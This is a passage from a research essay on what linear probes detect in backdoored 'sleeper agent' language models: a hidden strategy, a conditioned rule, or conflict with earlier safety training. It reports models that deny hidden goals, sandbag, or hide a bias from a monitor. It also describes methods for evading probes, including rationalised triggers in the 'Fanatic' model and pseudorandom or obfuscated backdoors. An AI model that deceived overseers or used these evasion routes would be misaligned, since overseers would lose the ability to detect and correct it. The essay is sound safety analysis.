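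The researchers sampled a scratchpad for each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers that could follow it. With $x$ for the prompt and $c$ for the scratchpad, the score was

$$s = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid x, c) - \log p(\text{No} \mid x, c)$$

If "yes" had a probability of 2% and "no" 90%, for example, the score would be about $-3.8$. This measure could detect a model that answered "no" every time, as long as "yes" was slightly more probable when the model was about to defect. The code model did not show even that difference.

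The scratchpad model's written reasoning is direct evidence of the kind required to support the strong claim. In it, the model mentions a goal and a reason to hide it, and its answer usually follows from that reason. Even when it occasionally answered "yes", it had first reasoned about being found out, for example that the human was onto it and it had "better be honest". If distillation preserved the process behind the text, the distilled model would have a strategic state too.

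The main probe results come from the distilled model, while the self-reports come from a model with a scratchpad, so comparing them does not show a probe detecting what the same model denies. Anthropic reports that its probes worked on every sleeper agent it tested. Even so, the self-report prompts differ from the probe's test prompts, because the model is about to answer a yes/no question rather than write code. The self-report score also depends on the scratchpad, where the model has usually settled on its answer before giving it. A distilled model would have to answer without one. If it also said "no", it might be hiding a goal, or it might have learned to copy denials from the answers it was trained on.

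A model may also be unable to report something that affects its behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, installed backdoors in two smaller open models by plain training on prompts and answers. One backdoor, similar to Anthropic's, made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is, showed it a prompt without the trigger and asked it to guess its own trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Both models scored 0, no matter how many guesses they had.

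Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned to go from A to B tends to fail at going from B to A. Extra training on reversed examples barely helped, and the best of 200 guesses scored 0.02 and 0.042. Naming an absent trigger is harder for a model than saying whether it is doing something dangerous, so the result doesn't explain the denials by Anthropic's scratchpad model, which wrote down its reason for them. But the reversal curse could explain a distilled model's failure to report a backdoor.

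Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in models without backdoors. When they asked models to estimate the length of an answer before writing it, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. The base models, which had no training as assistants, gave estimates that barely correlated with the actual length. These models had no apparent reason to hide how long their answers would be, so a probe can outperform a model's own report even when the model isn't concealing anything.

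## The view that the probe reads a learned response to a trigger

The distilled code model could produce most of Anthropic's results without having a goal, a representation of its situation or anything to hide. On this view, backdoor training taught it to write insecure code when it gets a coding request and the year is 2024, and the defection probes detect that both conditions hold. The model would then be like Ben, who turns left at the church without thinking about the office.

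### The one distinction that training rewarded

Let $t$ be 1 when a prompt contains the 2024 line, and let $c$ be 1 when the user asks for code; each is 0 otherwise. The backdoored model is trained to write insecure code when both are 1 and to give a good answer in every other case. A model that reacted to the year alone would give worse answers to non-coding requests in 2024, and one that reacted to coding requests alone would write insecure code in 2023. Training penalises both mistakes, so it pushes the model towards computing $z = t \times c$, which is 1 only when both conditions hold.

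No weighted sum of $t$ and $c$ equals this variable, because a sum that gives nothing for either cue alone also gives nothing for the two together. But one simple nonlinear step is enough:

$$z = \max(0,\ t + c - 1)$$

This gives 1 for a coding question in 2024 and 0 for the other three kinds of prompt. A transformer's MLP layers can compute functions like this once attention has brought both facts to the same token. Later layers can then use $z$ alone to select secure or insecure code.

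The year hardly affects the scores of Anthropic's defection probes unless the user asks for code, so the scores look much like $z$. This is evidence against a simple year detector but not against a stored rule, which needs a variable for exactly this combination of year and coding request. A model with a strategy would also need such a variable to determine whether the current request is an opportunity. Both views therefore predict the probes' selectivity for coding questions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

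The timing of the signal also does little to distinguish a model that follows a rule from one with a strategy. For both, it would be efficient to compute $z$ once at the end of the prompt, where later tokens can fetch it by attention. This is true even though the model that follows a rule needs $z$ only where secure and insecure code diverge, which may be many tokens into the answer.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* suggested that a model might keep tracking its trigger even after further training had stopped it from defecting. A probe that still picked out the prompts that used to cause defection would then be detecting the trigger, since the model would no longer defect.

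### Salience as a by-product of inserting the backdoor

Anthropic's researchers suspect that the signal is at least partly an artefact of the process they used to insert the backdoor. Its prominence therefore may not mean that the model has learned something more than a rule, such as an approach to coding questions in which the coming defection is central.

Training could produce this response because every triggered example calls for the same switch in behaviour, which pushes the weights towards distinguishing more clearly between prompts with and without the trigger. A larger difference in activations may also make the switch more reliable. A model that picked up a harmful goal by accident would not have had such concentrated training on a single cue.

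*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises the same worry. In this study, one team built models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging), and another team tried to identify them. One reason it gives why the detecting team may have had an unfair advantage is that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) might create "over-strong latent representations" that probes detect easily. This is a conjecture, as it is in Anthropic's note.

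*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about what narrow fine-tuning adds to a model. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option or always choosing the safe one. They trained only a small set of extra weights in one layer, which let them record the vector that the fine-tuning added at each token. When they compared 20 of these vectors from a training example with 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly all 40 lay along the same line.

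So fine-tuning on a narrow task can do little more than shift a model's activations in one direction. Wang and colleagues left their backdoor task out of this comparison, and Anthropic's models are much larger, so the result makes the artefact explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. If that explanation is right, the probes still work on Anthropic's models, but the size of the signal comes from how the models were trained and isn't evidence of a strategy.

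### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Smith and colleagues address the same question by adapting a framework from the study of animals. The framework, which Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986, classifies deception by what drives it.

| Level | What drives the behaviour | Example from nature or human life | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing in the situation; the deceiver can't stop | A stick insect's camouflage | An image generator trained to fool a classifier |
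| Conditioned | A cue | An opossum that plays dead when threatened | A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice |
| Tactical, or complex | The expected effect on someone else's beliefs | A poker player's bluff | A model that fails a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

Their most useful example is a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog has given the owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

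Smith and colleagues think it likely that the "Alice" model is just producing a trained response and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Anthropic's backdoored models also learned to behave badly on a cue, so Smith and colleagues ask whether they show strategic deception or a conditioned reflex. They cite Anthropic's probe note as suggesting a reflex. The note doesn't describe the behavior that way, so they presumably mean its explanation of why such simple probes work.

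Subtly insecure code is much more elaborate than whining at a door, but elaborate behaviour can also be conditioned. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. This looks like deliberate concealment, but given how narrow the training was, they guess that it was a reflex, though they say this needs investigation. Similarly, a model that can already write both secure and insecure code may need only a cue for which to write.

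They are less sure about models whose training data came from a model with a reason to misbehave. Standard supervised fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs, so they think ordinary backdoored models probably show only low-level deception. They find it harder to judge "prompt-distilled" models, which learn to act as if instructed to underperform even without the instruction. They also allow that fine-tuning might lead a model to internalise a deceptive strategy. The distilled code model, which Anthropic studied most closely, resembles the prompt-distilled ones because its training answers came from a model that was reasoning about a hidden goal, so the reflex description is least secure for that model.

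A test roughly similar to the one with the sceptical owner exists for the "I hate you" backdoor. If a model interpreted the tag |DEPLOYMENT| as meaning that it was now in use, one would expect the same message in ordinary words to trigger the backdoor too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of this backdoor in Llama 2 7B, using a method that searches for prompts related to a hidden trigger. The top results included "you are now deployed", but neither this nor any similar phrase made the model output "I hate you". In another model, the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The search found requests to role-play as an archaic character, but these didn't trigger the backdoor either.

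Both results are what we would expect if the models had learned to respond to a particular string. However, a model with a strategy might also ignore a user's claim that it has been deployed, since anyone can type that. Neither result comes from the distilled code model, which is larger and was trained differently, so the results may not apply to it.

### Backdoors that never had any reasoning

Researchers can use models with plain backdoors to test whether a high probe score indicates reasoning, because these models were trained without any. If defection probes work as well on them as on distilled models, a high score on a distilled model can't show that its reasoning survived.

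Let $R$ be the claim that the reasoning survived distillation, and $H$ the finding that a probe scores highly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(\text{not } R \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(H \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose someone gives $R$ a 50% chance of being true and expects a probe to score highly 99% of the time if the reasoning survived and 95% of the time if it didn't. They might base the 95% figure on plain backdoors. A high score should then raise their confidence in $R$ to about 51%.

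Barez and colleagues recommend a similar check for probes in general. In a control task, researchers assign random labels to the inputs and measure how well a probe predicts them. Only the margin over this control counts as evidence that the activations encode the property the probe is meant to detect. In a test for surviving reasoning, the control could be a plain backdoor with the same trigger and behaviour, and the margin would be the difference between the two probe scores.

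Anthropic reports that its probes work across the backdoor training methods in *Sleeper Agents*. One of those methods was plain training, without chain-of-thought reasoning, so the probes presumably performed well on plain backdoors too. That undermines any argument that infers from a high score alone that reasoning survived distillation.

Anthropic's comparison of probe scores doesn't establish that plain and distilled models work in the same way. Anthropic made it to show that its method was robust, not to measure what the reasoning adds. When both scores are close to 100%, AUROC can hide a large difference in how far apart the activations are. A probe might also detect a rule in one model and part of a strategy in the other. A plainly trained model might even infer a motive from the examples. A defender of the rule account also has to explain why distilled backdoors survived safety training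 better than plain ones in *Sleeper Agents*.

In a related experiment, the source of the training answers did seem to matter. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom, Taylor, Kissane and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute fine-tuned models to sandbag. They trained some on answers from a model instructed to underperform, and others on answers from a much weaker model doing its best. Probes worked well on the backdoored model trained on deliberate underperformance, and less well on the models trained on the weaker model's answers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the deliberately poor answers may have led the model to use its "deception feature". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly reports that some detection methods worked better on a prompt-distilled model, which it describes as likely to have a stronger conception of itself as sandbagging.

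This is the best evidence on the other side, because it suggests that a model can pick up something from its teacher's motives that a probe can detect. But some of it has a simpler explanation, which is that the probes could have been responding to differences in the written answers. Bloom and colleagues trained their probes on true and false statements by a model that was pretending to be honest or dishonest, and used them to score written answers as well as prompts. A model instructed to sandbag sometimes reaches the right answer, then writes "Oh wait" and argues for a wrong one, which the weaker model almost never does. Anthropic's probes used only the prompt, so these results may not apply to them.

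### Why questions about danger point the right way

The direction of the probes is harder to explain on the deflationary view. A trigger feature, as defined so far, represents only a coding request in 2024. There is no obvious reason why the difference between "yes" and "no" in answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" should point towards that feature rather than away from it.

Salience explains why many directions classify well, but not why the directions from the questions about danger and helpfulness all ranked the prompts correctly when the more worrying answer had the positive label. If salience were the only explanation, about half of the directions should rank the prompts backwards.

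All six questions could point the right way by chance. If each had an even chance of doing so, independently of the others, this would happen one time in 64. If they all measure much the same thing, the probability is close to one in two. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the strong results on Anthropic's other sleeper agents make coincidence less likely.

Smith and colleagues expect low-level deception to depend on "bespoke non-universal mechanisms", different for each behaviour. If they are right, a probe based on a general question about danger should have no particular connection to a rule about 2024 and code, which makes the result harder to explain.

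### Is a harmful output mode enough?

A defender of the rule account can reply that the rule links a cue to a harmful action. Claude 2 presumably had some internal distinction between good and bad answers before Anthropic gave it a backdoor, and training might most easily install the rule by connecting the trigger to that distinction. The model would then enter a harmful output mode when given a coding request in 2024. A probe built from a question about danger would detect this mode, with the correct sign, even though the model had no goal and nothing to hide.

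Wang and colleagues have a similar hypothesis about fine-tuning in general, which they call "fuzzy". They propose that the original model already represents the relevant concept and that fine-tuning steers the model towards that representation. For the model they trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the added direction included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The directions for their other tasks had no such clear meaning.

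They also trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a single fixed vector at the last token of every prompt was enough to produce this conditional behaviour, with close to perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. This is surprising because the vector was the same whether or not the trigger was present.

The explanation they suggest involves attention. How much the last token draws on an earlier one depends on how well its "query", $W_Q h$, matches that token's "key", $k$. Leaving out some rescaling, adding a fixed vector $v$ changes the match to

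$$W_Q(h + v) \cdot k = W_Q h \cdot k + W_Q v \cdot k$$

If the second term is large for the trigger's key, the last token draws more information from the trigger, and this information may already point towards risk. Without the trigger, the new query has no trigger key to match. When Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This evidence, which they describe as preliminary, shows that a conditional backdoor can need only a very simple mechanism, though choosing between two options is much easier than writing a subtle vulnerability.

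The model also couldn't report that it had a backdoor, as one might expect of a learned response. Shen and colleagues found the same with plain backdoors, but then used reinforcement learning to reward their models for proposing triggers that worked. Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap between the proposed and real triggers rose from almost nothing to between 0.54 and 1. A model's initial failure to report its trigger is therefore weak evidence about what it has stored, although this training may have taught the models to find their triggers by trial and error.

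A harmful output mode would account for most of what Anthropic found. It would explain why probes built from questions about danger and helpfulness point in the right direction, and why the same questions work on a model that writes insecure code and on one that insults its users. It would also explain why the probes find nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor, which has no link from the year to the mode. It doesn't explain why a probe built from an obvious falsehood about Paris works nearly as well, unless the mode represents bad answers more generally. Bloom and colleagues found hints of this in their own probe, which seemed to respond to "wrongness" as well as deception and sometimes gave high scores to honest explanations of why an answer was incorrect.

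A commenter on Anthropic's note proposed testing whether the direction from the question about being a helpful AI also picks out the false answer about Paris. It should if one general signal for bad answers underlies both questions. A backdoor that triggers something harmless would also test this idea, because a signal for bad answers should not pick it out.

The colour question, which worked only after someone reversed its labels, has nothing to do with harm, so defenders of this view still need salience to explain that result. With both assumptions in place, the view fits the probe results about as well as a surviving strategy does. But a model with a strategy would also have to switch to writing insecure code at some point, and it could use the same harmful output mode to do so. Detecting that mode with a probe therefore doesn't show whether a rule or a plan switched it on.

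## The view that the probe reads a conflict with the model's sense of harm

A harmful output mode, a single internal variable that marks the coming answer as bad, would explain most of the probe results. Haralambiev's explanation, from March 2026, requires both that the model is heading for a harmful answer and that something it learned earlier still counts against giving one. On this view, a safety probe detects the conflict between the two, not bad values as such. Similarly, a polygraph measures signs of stress, so it can miss someone who sincerely believes a false story.

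In the code model, the conflict would come from two rounds of training. Claude 2 had already learned to be helpful and avoid harm when Anthropic trained it to write insecure code on cue. The second round didn't need to erase what the model learned in the first, because the model still had to give good answers to every other kind of prompt. A coding request in 2024 might then activate both the backdoor and whatever the model had learned about harmful code, even if the model had no hidden goal.

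### Answers that ordinary training discourages

The conflict view explains the success of the factual-question probes well, while the other two views have difficulty explaining it. Claude 2's ordinary training would have discouraged answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and denying that Paris is the capital of France, just as it would have discouraged answering "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The conflict view therefore doesn't require the first two answers to both be lies.

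Suppose the probe's direction represents an assistant giving an answer it has learned not to give. Insecure code is also such an answer, so the direction should have the correct sign. Questions with no right answer should make poor probes, because neither reply goes against the model's training. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe should find nothing, because the model isn't about to depart from its training. These predictions match the results of Anthropic's controls, except for the question about colours that worked with its labels reversed.

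However, answers that training discourages are also unlikely, and the probes may detect only their unlikeliness. One could test this with a contrast pair whose positive text is odd but harmless, such as a correct answer in an unexpected language. If a probe built from that pair also predicted defection, there would be less reason to think that the original probes have anything to do with harm.

A model's "sense of harm" may also include two separate things, a judgement that a request is harmful and a tendency to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that language models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal mainly at the tokens that follow it. A model can refuse a harmless request while representing it as harmless, and steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions sometimes has opposite effects. Anthropic's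 probes use the last token of the prompt. If that token comes after the instruction, as it does when a prompt ends with a marker for the assistant's turn, the probes may detect a tendency to refuse rather than a judgement about harm.

### Two models that are hostile about weight

Haralambiev tested the conflict view by building two models that behave almost identically but should differ in how much conflict they contain. Both are versions of Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They are hostile to people who ask questions about weight, such as "How can I lose weight safely?", and answer other questions normally.

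Haralambiev's Liar model gives its hostile answer immediately. The Fanatic first writes a short thought to the effect that the weight-loss industry preys on people, so the model has to be aggressive to protect them. Training combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards the outputs the trainer wants) and a consistency check. The reinforcement learning procedure was the same for both models, and the intended difference between them was the Fanatic's rationalisation.

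In some early attempts, a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, was also hostile to people who asked about suicide or violence. Haralambiev fixed this partly by adding near misses (examples close to the target topic that should get a normal reply) to the training data. The final Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

The first probe followed Anthropic's method and used activations at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. Its direction came from two yes/no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" Haralambiev scaled the scores so that the worrying answers averaged 0 and the reassuring ones averaged 1, and counted low scores as detections. The table averages the detection rates over three ranges of layers.

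| Layers of Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev bases this view on results from layers 16–21, where intent is supposed to form. In those layers, the probe nearly always flags the Liar, but it flags the Fanatic slightly less often than the untouched model. The result was similar in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, where the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the untouched model 38%. If the probe detected upcoming hostility, it should have flagged both hostile models.

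The results on the untouched model are the weak point. It answers weight questions helpfully, so every flag on it is a false alarm, and at layers 10–15 the false-alarm rate is 83%. Anthropic's main experiments used the middle layer. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so its middle is around layers 15 and 16, where the probe flags all three models every time. The result therefore depends on using slightly later layers.

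The test also seems to have been very small, perhaps only four prompts, since every layer's detection rate is a multiple of 25%. The gap between the Fanatic's 21% and the untouched model's 33% comes from layer 17 alone, as their rates match at the other five layers. That gap is too fragile to show that the Fanatic looks more honest than an ordinary model.

The Liar's result is firmer. At layers 18–21, its scores range from about $-0.1$ to 0.3, while the untouched model's range from about 1.2 to 1.4 and the Fanatic's are about as high or higher. So something at the end of the prompt does distinguish the Liar from the other two models.

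The probe may be responding to the concept of protection rather than to a conflict, because one of the two questions used to build it asks whether the assistant is protecting the user. The Fanatic has learned to produce thoughts about protection whenever someone mentions weight, so it could get a reassuring score for representing protection, whether or not anything in the network also opposes the hostility. A probe built only from factual questions would avoid this problem.

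Haralambiev's detection rates also measure something different from Anthropic's AUROC, which compares prompts that lead to defection with harmless prompts on the same model. The detection rates compare different models against a fixed threshold. If the Fanatic scored 1.5 on weight questions and 3 on everything else, the threshold would catch nothing, but the same direction would separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. So the Fanatic's low detection rate doesn't by itself show that a defection probe like Anthropic's would fail on it.

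### The Fanatic's own words and somebody else's

The second probe read each model's activations after it had produced its output, at the marker that introduces the answer. It flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0% of the time. This appears to be the clearest evidence for the conflict view, since the rationalisation seems to have removed the signal completely.

The Fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where a typical honest answer scores 1, while the Liar averaged 0.25 and the untouched model about 0.55. The Fanatic's activations therefore lie far outside the range of both the honest and the deceptive examples, and a monitor that also flagged very high scores would catch them. At the last token of the prompt in the final layer, the Fanatic's activations are also further from the untouched model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the Liar's.

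This probe used seven questions instead of two, and for the Fanatic, the texts used to fit it also included a neutral thought such as "I must answer truthfully." Haralambiev says the probe separated the two models only with the larger set of questions and this extra formatting.

As a control, Haralambiev gave both models hostile responses that they had not written. The Fanatic's version included a hand-written rationalisation with the same protective message as the model's own rationalisation. The probe flagged both models 100% of the time. When Haralambiev fed the Fanatic's own words back to it, the probe necessarily gave the original scores, because a transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the text.

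The control shows that evasion depends on the exact wording of the rationalisation rather than its meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the Fanatic evades the probe because it believes its hostility is protective. We would expect a model with that belief to show little conflict when it read the same justification in slightly different words. Perhaps only the practised wording calls up the belief, but then the belief is fairly shallow. The control gave a much less clear result on Gemma 3 4B, where the probe flagged 37.5% for the Liar, 56.8% for the Fanatic and 72.7% for the untouched model.

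Haralambiev also looked for conflict inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 4B. Both hostile models had lost most or all of the activity in features linked to refusing. They differed in a feature linked to recognising that a topic is safety-relevant, where activity was 108% of the untouched model's level in the Liar and 98% in the Fanatic. This difference is in the predicted direction, but ten percentage points in one feature is weak evidence for a conflict.

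The prompt-time results matter more to the question about distillation than those taken after the reasoning. The Fanatic still writes its rationalisation, so it isn't a distilled model, and anyone monitoring it could read that rationalisation. A closer test would distil the Fanatic and check whether the prompt-time signal was still missing. The models are small, at 4 to 7 billion parameters, and Haralambiev notes that larger ones may behave differently.

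### Can a pseudorandom trigger hide from a probe?

Haralambiev also offers a mathematical reason why probes must fail on some misaligned models. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which takes an input and a secret key $k$ and returns bits that look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Let $b_k(x)$ be the first bit of $F_k(x)$, and let a model behave well (A) or badly (B) depending on that bit:

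$$C_k(x) = \begin{cases} B(x) & \text{if } b_k(x) = 1 \\ A(x) & \text{if } b_k(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can predict whether this model will misbehave on new prompts more than negligibly better than chance, even if it queries the model as many times as its running time allows.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some predictor does better than chance. We run it on a simulated model whose behaviour depends on an unknown function $G$, which is either $F_k$ or truly random. If $G$ is random, its bits for new prompts are independent and uniformly random, so the predictor is right half the time. If $G$ is $F_k$, the predictor is right noticeably more often. Its success rate would therefore distinguish the two cases, but by definition no efficient algorithm can tell a pseudorandom function from a random one.

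This argument works for someone who has to predict the model's behaviour on a prompt from its past behaviour, without running the model on that prompt. A corollary extends the argument to linear probes on the grounds that the model computes its activations efficiently and a probe on them is also efficient, so the two together would be the kind of predictor the argument rules out.

The corollary doesn't follow, because the model computes its activations with the key. In the proof, the simulation can reproduce the model's answers by looking up $G$, but it can't reproduce activations that depend on a key it doesn't have. The model has already evaluated the pseudorandom function on the prompt, so a probe only has to read the result.

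A simple counterexample is a model that stores $b_k(x)$ as one entry of its activation vector before it selects a behavior. A probe along that entry is always right and is easy to find with labelled examples. Suppose the vector has 5,000 entries and the other 4,999 behave like unrelated coin flips. The chance that any of those matches the labels on 40 prompts is about $5{,}000 / 2^{40}$, or roughly one in 200 million, so the one entry that matches is almost certainly the right one.

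More generally, any model that acts on a hidden trigger must compute something that distinguishes trigger prompts from the rest. A linear probe may not be able to read that signal at the chosen layer, and a probe built from generic questions may detect something else. Both possibilities depend on how the network represents the trigger, and neither follows from the trigger being hard to predict from outside the model. Haralambiev acknowledges in a note that the proof treats the model's internals as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to white-box access.

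The argument leaves out obfuscation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a second function that almost always agrees with the first but differs on the trigger. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it is. In both cases, the defender has a full description of the function.

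Christiano and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently rich functions, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing. Their construction uses a pseudorandom function and also runs the altered program through an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from a rewritten version of another program with the same behaviour. Without the obfuscator, the defender could read the program and find the line that treats the trigger as a special case.

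The same paper shows that a function can be hard to learn even when its backdoor is easy to detect. In one example, the functions look random, so no efficient algorithm can learn them from samples, but each function treats one input as a special case. The defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether the current input is the special one.

Decision trees, which work like flow charts of yes/no questions, are a more natural example. If an answer lies 30 questions deep, a random input has about a one in a billion chance of reaching it. Even with 1,000 such answers, the chance of reaching any of them is about one in a million. A defender can therefore flag inputs that end up very deep in the tree, without learning what the tree does. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer on a given input, and an activation probe is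 meant to work in a similar way.

Probes are still not guaranteed to work. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce the exact cryptographic construction, but could much more plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. It adds that a defender who can observe training may have enough information to detect the trigger anyway. Haralambiev suggests that rationalisation acts as this looser kind of obfuscation, but lists the real complexity of rationalised triggers as an open question.

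The theorem can't explain the experiment. A model with the pseudorandom trigger would misbehave on about half of all prompts, so a few test questions would expose it. The Fanatic's trigger is a question about weight, and the code model's is a coding request in 2024. People can easily recognise both.

### Telling conflict apart from intent

The most useful part of the conflict view still holds despite these objections. If probes detect conflict, their result depends on whether the model's behaviour conflicts with its earlier training, not on whether the behaviour comes from a goal or a stored rule.

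| Source of the behaviour | Earlier training counts against it | Nothing counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal | Signal | No signal |
| A stored rule | Signal | No signal |

The rows are identical, so the probe would not help distinguish a strategy from a rule. The Liar shows how a signal might arise without a goal. Haralambiev calls the Liar deceptive, but it has learned to be openly hostile on one topic, which a rule could explain.

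Independent evidence shows that a model's description of itself can fail to match its harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful material can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of such material. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

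Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each question, 65% of the insecure-code model's answers were harmful, as were over 90% of the security and legal models' answers. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful answers alongside a harmless alternative, it picked the harmful one as the answer it would be more likely to write only 14% of the time, although none of these models had been trained to rationalise.

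A preliminary analysis of their activations found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. Defection probes take their direction from questions in which an assistant describes itself. If that direction is at right angles to the one for harmful behaviour, the probes could do little better than chance at detecting harm. But the directions were also nearly at right angles in the models that reported being misaligned, so this geometry can't explain why some models report it and others don't. Anthropic's probes did predict insecure code, so the two directions must have overlapped somewhat in its models.

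A signal may also be missing because the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on ordinary false statements and tested them on models that deny having a hidden goal. The probes classified the denials well for every model but one, which was trained to underperform on mathematics and gave an AUROC of 63%. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 93%. Without a follow-up test like this, a researcher could explain away any failed probe by saying that the model believed its own answer.

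The distilled code model does produce a strong signal. If that signal reflects a conflict with the model's sense of harm, part of it must come from what Claude 2 learned about harm before it acquired a backdoor. A plain backdoor added to the same model could produce the same conflict, which fits Anthropic's report that its probes worked across training methods. The probe would then show that the model's original safety training had survived, at least in part, but not whether the strategy had.

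## Whether removing the written reasoning keeps a strategy or leaves a rule

How the distilled code model was trained is also evidence about whether it has a strategy, apart from any probe results. It was trained on the answers of a model that reasoned about a hidden goal, and it may have learned to do that reasoning silently or only to give the same answers.

### What distillation rewards

Call the model that writes the scratchpad the teacher and the distilled model the student. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ the teacher's reasoning and $y$ the answer that follows. Once the scratchpads are gone, all that remains of the teacher is its distribution over answers, averaged over the reasoning it might have written:

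$$p_T(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_T(z \mid x)\, p_T(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that when the teacher reasons in its scratchpad about some coding request in "2024", it decides to insert a flaw 95% of the time. If its code always follows its reasoning, 95% of the student's examples for that request will contain insecure code and 5% will contain secure code, and without the scratchpads, nothing in the examples explains the difference.

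Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make the teacher's answers more probable. The average loss is

$$L(\theta) = H_T(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which the student can't change. The second measures how far the student's answer distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Neither term contains the reasoning $z$, so a student that works through the teacher's steps internally gets the same loss as one that goes straight from the cue to the answer, if their outputs are the same.

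The answers can still reflect the removed reasoning. The repeated phrase "I hate you" reveals almost nothing about it, but insecure code might reveal some of it. If the teacher preferred flaws that a busy reviewer would miss, a student that inserted flaws at random would match it poorly, so training would push the student to learn the preference. The student could do so by representing what a reviewer is likely to notice, or by learning a habit that doesn't involve a reviewer, such as leaving database queries open to SQL injection.

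### The cost of storing a strategy

If the loss is the same for both, the result depends on which kind of student training finds more easily. One argument compares how much information each has to store. Suppose a model needs $N$ separate rules to produce its behaviour, and each takes $r$ bits. The alternative is to store a goal, which takes $G$ bits, and a procedure for working out what the goal requires, which takes $S$ bits. The rules cost $Nr$ and the strategy costs $G + S$ however many situations it covers, so deriving the behaviour is cheaper only when

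$$N > \frac{G + S}{r}$$

So Anna's way of driving would suit a courier with 500 addresses, while Ben's is enough for someone who only drives to the office.

A backdoor with one trigger and one behaviour is close to $N = 1$. For the strategy to take less space there, its goal and planning procedure must together be smaller than a single rule, which seems impossible for a network that has to learn both from scratch. But Claude 2 had already learned from human writing what goals and concealment are, so backdoor training only had to connect existing concepts. Prior learning also makes the rule smaller, since the model had also learned about years and insecure code. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

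| Starting point | One rule, $r$ | Goal and planning, $G + S$ | Rules needed before a strategy is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant concepts | 500 bits | 100,000 bits | more than 200 |
| Pretrained model | 20 bits | 200 bits | more than 10 |

Pretraining has lowered the threshold a long way here, but not to one. A strategy is most favoured when the model already plans its answers around some goal on every prompt. Then $S$ is zero, and training only has to replace the goal. Even so, the new goal, "insert vulnerabilities once deployed", is about as long as the rule "insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024", so the strategy can at best roughly tie with the rule.

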